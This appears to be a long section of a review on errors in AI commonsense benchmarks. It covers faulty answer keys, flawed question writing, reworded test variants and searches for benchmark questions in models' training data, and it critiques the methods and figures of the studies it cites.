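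The effect of implausible wrong endings looks small in the last row because 85% of the questions have one, so these questions largely determine the "all" row too. Accuracy on the other 15% can be calculated from the published figures. For Llama it is (62 − 0.851 × 64) / 0.149, or about 51%, 13 points lower than on the questions with an implausible ending. The same calculation gives about 73% for Qwen with mean scoring and 86% with written answers. Rounding makes each estimate uncertain by up to six points. Some of the gap comes from the source of the questions, since WikiHow questions are easier for all the models and have more implausible endings.

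*BenchMarker* reports a similar pattern for PIQA and OpenBookQA. It uses language models to check each question against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exams, such as keeping the options similar in length. Ten models averaged 90% on the PIQA questions that broke at least two rules and 93% on the rest. On OpenBookQA, the averages were 86% and 92%. The flawed questions might also be harder for reasons other than their writing.

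Some of the rules don't suit these tests. One forbids asking the test-taker to complete an unfinished sentence, which is what HellaSwag's video questions do. All the HellaSwag questions in the sample broke at least two rules. That would make them unacceptable in nursing exams, but in HellaSwag the violations are partly due to the format.

*BenchMarker* also reports that writing errors change which model ranks first. In a pool of 12 tests, removing every question that broke two or more rules moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less, swapping Gemini and Claude between second and third. So Gemini's move past Claude doesn't depend on removing faulty questions in particular, but Claude's further drop to fourth might.

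### How high a perfect reader could score

Errors in the answer key limit the score of a reader who never makes a mistake. Take the figures from Chizhov and colleagues at face value. On the 8.0% of questions with several right endings, a perfect reader who has to choose between two equally good ones will pick the keyed ending half the time and lose 4.0 points. On the 1.1% where another ending is better, the reader always loses. The ceiling is then

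100 − 8.0 / 2 − 1.1 = 94.9%

This is close to the human score of 95.6%. The calculation is only illustrative because it ignores overlap between the two categories and assumes that no question has three right endings.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the 8.0% figure, which is uncertain. *BenchMarker* found more than one right answer in 18% of a sample of up to 1,000 HellaSwag questions, which would lower the ceiling to about 90%. The difference between 8.0% and 18% is much too large to be sampling error. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this judgement, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Chizhov and colleagues asked about all the faults at once, while *BenchMarker* used a separate prompt for each rule, with a definition and six examples.

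People did no better at identifying equally good endings. Chizhov and colleagues compared the lists and found an overlap of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, between their two human readers, and 0.03 between Gemini and either reader. They dropped this judgement from further analysis as too subjective.

GPT-4 scored 95.3% in 2023. With a true ceiling of 90%, that would be impossible unless the model could tell which of two good endings was marked correct. It might have been able to, because a person wrote the marked ending and a machine wrote the other, or because it had seen the question before. But it is at least as likely that many of the 18% have one ending that is slightly better than the rest.

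The wrong-key figure of 1.1% may be too low, because Gemini knew the intended answer and may have been biased towards it. The two human readers chose the same best ending as Gemini on 89% and 95% of the questions, and agreed with each other on 86%. Gemini nearly always chose the keyed ending, so if the readers didn't know the key, 89% and 95% are rough estimates of their individual accuracy on the test. Both are below the 95.6% obtained by majority vote.

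### The dispute over WinoGrande's sentences

The question about WinoGrande is whether its sentences are Winograd schemas at all. The model for the genre is a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. Changing one word moves "they" from the councilmen to the demonstrators. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out six requirements for a schema:

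1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. Basic facts about which words can go together don't settle the answer. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. Counting which words often appear together doesn't settle it either.
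6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

Davis wrote most of the original puzzles, at about three an hour, and had to abandon many promising sentences because no natural version met all the requirements. Kocijan and colleagues argue that WinoGrande's crowd workers often failed to meet them. In one example, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. They say this fails the fifth requirement because "anxiety" and "nerves" often appear together. Another sentence says that a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two was square, which gives the answer away. A third, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel because one of the two "could partially injure them", is hard to follow.

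The tablecloth sentence is clearly flawed, but the first example is more debatable. "Nerves" is associated with anxiety, not with the name Robert, so the solver still has to work out who has the anxiety. This shortcut is weaker than the one in the original puzzles, where a word such as "fast" goes directly with one of the two candidates. Kocijan and colleagues picked their examples by hand and give no count of faulty sentences, so the examples show that some bad questions passed AFLite and the human checks, but not how many.

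The two teams also disagree about how many questions have lost their twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues put it at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Part of the gap could come from the method of counting. If 33 of 100 questions have no twin, the other 67 form about 33 pairs, so the single questions make up a third of all questions but half of all groups, counting each pair and each single question as one group. If Kocijan and colleagues counted groups, their 56% would correspond to about 39% of the questions. But they describe their figure as a share of the questions, and if that is right, fewer than half of WinoGrande's questions still have the protection that its design was meant to provide.

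### Finding wrong keys in OpenBookQA from the pattern of answers

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for faulty questions by checking which models got them right. They started from a standard model of exams, in which the chance that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly depends only on the test-taker's ability θᵢ and the question's difficulty zⱼ:

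P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − zⱼ)))

A more able model has a better chance on every question, so a model that gets one question right is more likely to get any other question right. The correlation between two questions should therefore never be negative. A wrong answer key breaks this pattern because strong models are marked wrong for giving the correct answer, while weak models that guess are sometimes marked right. This makes a question suspicious if it correlates negatively with most of the others.

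Truong and colleagues applied this to the 500 OpenBookQA test questions, using the answers of 91 models, and checked the 50 most suspicious questions against public sources such as Wikipedia. One asks what all cells use cellular respiration for. The answer key gives "release waste", although "release energy" was an option. Another asks whether cold-blooded animals are often fast, large, hairless or slow. The key gives "hairless", but Truong and colleagues say it should be "slow".

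The first correction is right, but the second is doubtful. Fish, frogs and snakes have no hair, and many are fast, so the original key is at least defensible. The statistics show that strong models tend to choose a different answer from the key, which can happen either because the key is wrong or because the models share a mistaken association.

They ran the same procedure on nine tests, and in the test with the highest rate, the checkers confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged questions. Even at that rate, OpenBookQA would have 42 faulty questions, or 8.4% of the test, plus any that the method missed. The method can't detect a fault that every model handles in the same way, because then there is no variation to correlate. It can also flag a valid question that tests a different skill from the rest.

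GPT-4o scored 96.6% on OpenBookQA, disagreeing with the answer key on only 17 of the 500 questions. Unless it had memorised wrong answers, this suggests that clearly wrong answers in the key are much rarer than 8.4%. Some of the 17 disagreements could be due to errors in the key, and a gap of two or three questions between models that score this high may come entirely from such errors.

### PIQA, ReCoRD and StoryCloze

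Some PIQA questions have two workable solutions by design, and the right answer is the more convenient one. Bisk and colleagues give the example of making sure that every clock in a house is accurate. One solution is to have a person call out the time from a solar clock while someone else goes round adjusting the others. The other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. A reader who understands the physics but disagrees about convenience is marked wrong. The PIQA team also found right answers among the models' "mistakes", but a web search could settle those cases.

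PIQA also has language errors that probably raise scores. Chizhov and colleagues looked for them with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, which flagged 34% of the wrong solutions but only 13% of the right ones. Each question has just one wrong solution, so these figures are directly comparable, unlike HellaSwag's. Workers probably made some of these errors while editing a good solution into a bad one. This imbalance may partly explain why models do well on PIQA without seeing the goal.

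For ReCoRD, the main evidence is still the 100 development questions that Zhang and colleagues read, six of which were ambiguous. With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues also built the test and were judging questions that had already passed their checks, so the 6% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. If it is right and each ambiguous question has two equally good names, a perfect reader would score about 97%. Humans scored 91.3%, so most of their mistakes came from something other than ambiguity, such as careless reading.

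Neither *BenchMarker* nor Chizhov and colleagues covered StoryCloze. Questions with two right answers are probably less common there than in HellaSwag, because all three StoryCloze checkers had to agree on both endings, whereas HellaSwag's checkers only rated how likely each ending was.

### How far to trust a model as an auditor

The *BenchMarker* team tested 23 models as judges of writing errors against labels from experienced human annotators. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 82% of the time. But a judge that never reported any error would have agreed 74% of the time, because most questions don't break any given rule. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of lucky agreement:

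κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa was 0.53, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The human annotators agreed with each other at least 85% of the time on every rule.

Rare faults are the hardest for a model to count. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model judges both good and bad questions correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 95 of the bad questions, but also 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about one in six flags will be correct. Chizhov and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they rechecked flagged questions in four rare categories, such as endings that make no sense, as few as 60% of the flags in some categories were correct.

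Error rates also depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged language errors in 24% of HellaSwag's right endings, while Gemma 4 E4B flagged them in 12%. A single judge is more useful for comparing error rates than for estimating how many errors there are. A judge that flags too many errors probably does so in both right and wrong answers, so PIQA's gap between 34% and 13% is better evidence than either number alone.

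Truong and colleagues report much better results with OpenAI's o1, which identified faulty questions with 98% precision in a sample of 100 from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faults there were grading errors, such as a program rejecting "7.00" when the key was "7". Only about one was a wrong key and one an ambiguous question, so the result is very weak evidence that a model can find the faults that matter most in HellaSwag or OpenBookQA. For those faults, it is safer to do what Truong and colleagues did with OpenBookQA, where they used statistics to make a short list and people checked every question on it, although people can get it wrong too, as with the hairless animals.

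## Reworded questions and copies in training data

Even with a perfect answer key, a question can still produce a misleading score if the model has seen it before. Researchers check for this by altering the questions to see whether the score drops, or by searching the training text for copies. Both results need careful interpretation, because altering a question can make it harder for other reasons, and a copy in the training text doesn't always help a model answer.

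### HellaSwag in seven other forms

*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains seven variants of each of 1,600 questions, 11,200 in all. Some of the original questions came from HellaSwag and the rest from a Chinese version that the team built. Alibaba's Qwen-Max model drafted 24,260 variants, and people rejected more than half. The table shows variants of a question in which a lady walks to a barbell, bends down, grabs the pole and lifts the weight over her head.

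| Variant | Change | Right answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | new wording for the opening and the right ending | she hoists the barbell above her head |
| Reversal | gives the ending and asks for the opening | she walks to a barbell and grabs the pole |
| Cause | gives the whole story and asks for the reason | she is exercising |
| Ordering | shuffles the sentences | walk, grab, lift |
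| Changed scenario | alters the opening so that a wrong ending becomes right | she swings and lands in her arms |
| Negation | ends the opening with "will not" | she swings and lands in her arms |
| Missing answer | alters the opening so that no ending fits | none of the four |

The team tested 41 models. These are some of the English results, in percent:

| Test-taker | Originals | Average over variants | Original and variant both right |
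|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6 | 96.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 73.6 | 41.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.5 | 41.3 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.0 | 47.8 | 35.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a true understanding of the commonsense knowledge involved, but the poor averages behind this combine very different tasks. Restatement is the closest test of whether a model depends on familiar wording, and it lowered scores very little. It should have lowered them a lot if the models were reciting memorised endings. However, Qwen-Max reworded the right ending but not the wrong ones, which may have hidden a loss by making the right ending the most fluent of the four.

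Negation lowered scores the most. Models averaged 9% on negated questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they were systematically favouring wrong answers. The barbell example suggests two reasons. After "The lady will not", the right answer, "swings and lands in her arms", is ungrammatical, while two of the wrong answers start with "bend" and "adjust" and are grammatical. Likelihood scoring, which was used for the open models, penalises bad grammar. People also rarely write that somebody will not do something absurd, so a good text predictor should assign a higher probability to something the lady might plausibly have done, which is a wrong answer here.

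The answer marked correct in the changed-scenario example is doubtful. The lady changes her mind about lifting the barbell, and in the marked answer she "swings and lands in her arms" instead. Another option, that she pulls the barbell forward, seems at least as good. Negation and changed scenarios together account for more than half of the drop for almost every model.

The last column of the table, the share of pairs where a model gets both questions right, adds little to its separate accuracies on originals and variants. If Llama 3's results on the two were unrelated, it would get both right on 0.725 × 0.413, or 29.9%, of the pairs, and the actual figure is 30.6%. For GPT-4o, the expected figure is 62.2% and the actual one is 63.1%. Knowing that one of these models got the original right therefore barely helps predict whether it will get a variant right, which would be odd if both tested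 the same knowledge. Negation may explain some of this, since a model that strongly prefers the original ending is more likely to fail a negated variant.

The scores also depend on the prompt. The open models' average on the English variants rose from 44% to 62% when the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step in English. With the instruction but no examples, it fell to 37%. InternLM2.5-20B was the best open model on the English originals, but Qwen2.5-72B beat it by almost seven points on the variants. That could be because the Qwen models are more robust, or because a model from the same family had written much of the text.

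### WinoGrande's twins

WinoGrande's twin sentences have opposite answers, so they allow a consistency check without any rewriting. A stricter score would count a pair only if the model gets both sentences right. Models that score 70% on single sentences can have different pair scores. If a model solves 40% of the pairs and picks the same answer for both sentences in the rest, its pair score is 40%. If it instead picks at random for each sentence in the rest, it gets both right a quarter of the time, and its pair score is 55%. If it solves 70% of the pairs and gets both sentences wrong in the others, its pair score is 70%.

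The check only works for questions that still have their twin after the filtering.

### WinoGrande with the blank at the end

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, rewrote WinoGrande's development questions so that the blank comes at the end. Five language models generated new versions, and the team picked the best for each question, fixing 433 by hand. It also dropped 82 of the 1,267 questions (6.5%) because they had bad grammar or word associations gave the answer away. The majority vote of workers had disagreed with the answer key on a similar share of questions.

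All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the new versions. Llama 2 70B, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues take this as a sign that WinoGrande overestimates how well models reason.

But the scoring rule changed along with the sentences. The program used suffix scoring on the originals. The reworded sentences end with the blank, so there is no suffix to compare, and the program scored the candidates themselves, which favours common or short words. Gevers and colleagues prefer the new rule because it measures the model's own choice of word, but they acknowledge that they can't tell which change caused the drop. They plan another version that rewords the sentences and keeps the old rule.

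Some of the new sentences may also have a different answer. In one example from the prompt given to the five models, Jill buys a new dress, wears an old hat and figures that the ___ would be *less* noticeable. The example's rewrite says that the *more* noticeable item would be the ___, which changes the answer from the hat to the dress. People looked at every rewrite, but the formal check on a sample of 100 covered only grammar and the position of the blank. Changed answers can't explain most of the drop, because if 5% of them had flipped, a model that scores 69% would lose about two points.

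For a more informative comparison, the team also reworded 100 of the original Winograd puzzles, which are common on the web, and 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. The table gives the average of the same ten models.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, development set | 68.7 | 59.4 | 9.3 |
| WinoGrande, 100 test questions | 67.9 | 58.5 | 9.4 |
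| Winograd puzzles, 100 | 81.9 | 58.0 | 23.9 |

The two WinoGrande rows are almost the same, so there is no sign that the public answers to the development set have inflated its scores. The older puzzles lose about 15 points more, which erases their lead over WinoGrande. Memorisation is a good explanation for that, though rewording may also have broken the word associations that made some of the old puzzles easy. The new procedure seems to lower scores by about nine points even when nobody suspects memorisation.

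### Global PIQA

Writing new questions avoids the problem of changing old ones. *Global PIQA* (2025) did this in PIQA's format, with more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. It covers 141 language varieties in two parts. For one part, native speakers wrote questions in 136 varieties, without translating any from PIQA. The organisers asked them to write about things an average speaker would know and to make the two solutions as similar as possible. The organisers then dropped questions that looked trivial and, where they had enough to choose from, questions whose solutions had very different lengths. They kept exactly 100 questions per variety, favouring those about local food, customs or traditions.

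The other part translates the same 103 questions into 131 language varieties and has four options instead of two. Even questions meant to be neutral could be hard to translate, and the team dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. On this part, Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. The physical facts are the same in every language, so a PIQA-style score partly measures how well a model reads the language of the question.

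The English set has only 100 questions, so it can reveal a large problem with PIQA but not a small one. A model that scores 85% on it could easily have scored anywhere from 78% to 92%. In the tests by Chizhov and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B scored less than two points lower on the new English questions than on PIQA. If copies of PIQA had inflated its score by 15 points, the new questions would probably have shown it, provided they are about as hard. They could not have shown an inflation of three points, because measuring a score that precisely takes nearly 600 questions.

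### "None of the above" as the right answer

In 2025, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco proposed another test, which replaces the right answer with "none of the above". A model can then no longer find the right answer by recognising it, but can still reject the remaining options by reasoning.

Chizhov and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 12B. On HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and the English Global PIQA, the model chose the new option for only 5–8% of the questions it had originally got right, compared with 24–32% of those it had got wrong. The team suggests that the answers originally marked correct for some of the questions it got wrong may be faulty.

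The meaning of a switch to "none of the above" depends on how the program scored the answers. Under likelihood scoring, removing one option doesn't change the scores of the others. If a wrong ending B originally scored higher than the right ending A, and "none of the above" now scores higher than B, the phrase must also score higher than A. The switch then shows only that a stock phrase was more probable than any of the endings. This would happen most often in questions where all the endings are improbable, which are also the ones the model tends to get wrong. If the model saw all the options together and wrote its choice, the switch would be stronger evidence about the answer key.

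The low rate on the other questions is just as hard to interpret, because "None of the above" is a strange way to continue a story about a man on a roof. A text predictor should give it a low score even if it can identify the other endings as wrong.

### What GPT-3 had already read

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for copies of its test questions before it published the scores in 2020. The program stripped out punctuation and capital letters and looked for shared runs of words. The length of the run depended on the test, from 8 words for PIQA and OpenBookQA to 13 for the other four. One match anywhere in the training text was enough to flag a question. OpenAI then compared the score on the unflagged questions with the score on all of them. These results are for the largest GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt:

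| Test | Flagged questions | Score on flagged | Score on unflagged | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 6,110 of 10,000 | 90.3 | 88.2 | 89.5 |
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 31 of 500 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| HellaSwag | 152 of 10,042 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| StoryCloze | 2 of 1,871 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| WinoGrande | 0 of 1,267 | – | 77.7 | 77.7 |

Using only the unflagged questions would lower the six-test average by about 0.7 points, mostly because of PIQA. The ten-point gap between PIQA's flagged and unflagged questions is too large to be chance, but OpenAI saw a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. OpenAI suspected that the questions workers had copied from web pages were easier, but said it could not prove this and marked its PIQA results with an asterisk.

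OpenAI had already tried to delete passages that overlapped with its tests from GPT-3's training data, so the low counts for some tests do not show that the web was free of their text. A bug left some of these passages in, mainly in long documents such as books. The filter also ignored any run of words found in more than ten documents. That might explain why so much of ReCoRD remained, since many sites reprint the same news story. Without filtering, a developer's training data could contain far more of HellaSwag's text than GPT-3's did.

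### Copied questions and copied sources

A model's training data can include the source text for a question but not the question itself. How much this helps the model depends on how the test's makers used that text.

- For ReCoRD, anyone who has read the news story has read the missing name in its place.
- For HellaSwag, a copy of the WikiHow article contains the right ending word for word, and none of the wrong ones.
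- For PIQA, workers used Instructables pages only as a prompt for ideas, but GPT-3's overlaps suggest that some of them copied text.
- For OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and StoryCloze, workers wrote the text themselves, so a copy of a source gives little away.

A model that learns what to do next from a how-to article has learned something real, so having read the source is not exactly cheating. But the score is meant to measure whether the model can work out a likely continuation, and remembering one particular article doesn't show that.

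Artetxe and colleagues trained on two collections that may overlap with the test questions. CC-News, about a sixth of their training text, contains 63 million English news articles. CC-Stories, about 7%, is web text that earlier researchers selected because it resembled the story-like style of Winograd puzzles.

CC-Stories dates from 2018, the year before WinoGrande, so it can't contain WinoGrande's questions. It could still have given the Meta models extra training on similar sentences, but any such effect was small. GPT-3 was trained on a different mix of data, and the Meta models scored within a point of it on WinoGrande at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, below it at two of those sizes and above it at the other.

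ReCoRD's overlap with CC-News is probably limited, because that crawl ran from September 2016 to February 2019 and at least some of ReCoRD's stories are older, such as the example about the 2014 Led Zeppelin suit. Old stories stay online, though, so they may be in the general web text that made up almost two thirds of Meta's data. At the same three sizes, Meta's models scored 0.4 to 1.1 points below GPT-3 on ReCoRD. The comparison is weak because the companies scored ReCoRD differently, but it provides no evidence that the extra news helped.

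### Searches of open training text

Most developers no longer publish their training data, so recent searches rely on open collections. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of text. It covers the Pile, a 2020 collection that many open models have used, a larger collection called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl snapshots of the web from January to March 2025. They looked for 24 tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and OpenBookQA. For each question, they took every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word and calculated

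η = strings found in the collection / all strings from the question

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Twelve of the 24 tests had more than trivial overlap, which was highest in SQuAD, a reading test, at up to 40%. Most of the overlapping questions appeared with their correct answers.

The search covers only the question, or the passage if there is one, so a match doesn't show whether the training data contains the test itself or only its source. For example, a WikiHow article matches the opening of the HellaSwag question made from it and also contains the right ending. Exact matching also misses some copies. A WinoGrande sentence of 20 words and 110 characters gives about 11 strings, and a blank in the middle falls inside ten of them. A web page that quotes the sentence with "Robert" filled in would match only the remaining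 string, so the question would count as clean.

Gevers and colleagues used a looser search for WinoGrande's development questions. For each question, they found the longest run of words that also occurs in the training text, then had OpenAI's o1 check whether the surrounding text contained the whole sentence. They found none of the questions in the Pile. In RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind the first LLaMA models, they found 22 questions, or 1.7%. Each appeared once, in an academic paper that quotes examples from the test. LLaMA did not do significantly better on those 22, but with so few questions the standard error is about nine points, which is too large to detect a modest advantage.

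The largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52% on the reworded questions. Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so the Pile result means that copied questions can't have caused that drop. By contrast, about 30% of the old Winograd puzzles are in the Pile and 58% are in RedPajama.

### How much copies could explain

A simple bound shows how far copies could raise a score. If a share *f* of the questions is in the training text, and the model would otherwise get a share *p* of those right, then perfect memory of the copies adds

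f × (1 − p)

For WinoGrande in RedPajama, with *f* at 1.7% and *p* at 77%, the bound is 0.4 points. For GPT-3 on PIQA, using its accuracy on unflagged questions for *p*, the bound is about 6 points. GPT-3 scored 3 points higher on the full set of PIQA questions than on the unflagged ones. On ReCoRD, the bound is about 7 points and the difference was 1.3 points. Most of the flagged ReCoRD questions were therefore either not memorised or easy enough that memory made no difference.

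With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 79.3% on HellaSwag and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. Under this bound, GPT-4 would have had to memorise about 77% of the questions for copies alone to explain the difference. Quotations in papers could supply far fewer than that. However, HellaSwag's development set is a public download with the answers included, so a model that trained on the file has seen all 10,042 questions.

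Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination isn't the main reason models often give the same HellaSwag answer with and without the opening. Many of the unchanged answers are wrong, and a model that had memorised the test would repeat right ones. The pattern also appears in models whose training data is open. The team also measured how close each question is to its nearest neighbour in HellaSwag's training set, using embeddings from a small sentence model. If exposure to HellaSwag caused the unchanged answers, questions that closely resemble a training question should have more of them. The team found no significant difference for Llama 3.2 1B or the other models it checked.

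That last test is weaker than the other two arguments because it measures how close a question is to HellaSwag's training questions, not to the text the model was trained on. If a model had trained on the development file itself, every question would be equally familiar, and the test would find no difference between near and distant ones. The test is better suited to detecting a model that trained on HellaSwag's training questions and picked up their patterns.

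Chizhov and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination in models with closed training data. Gevers and colleagues add that questions may enter the training data later, when developers tune a model to follow instructions, and a search of the original training text would miss those. So the evidence against contamination is fairly good for WinoGrande and for small models with open data, but much weaker for the closed models with the highest scores.
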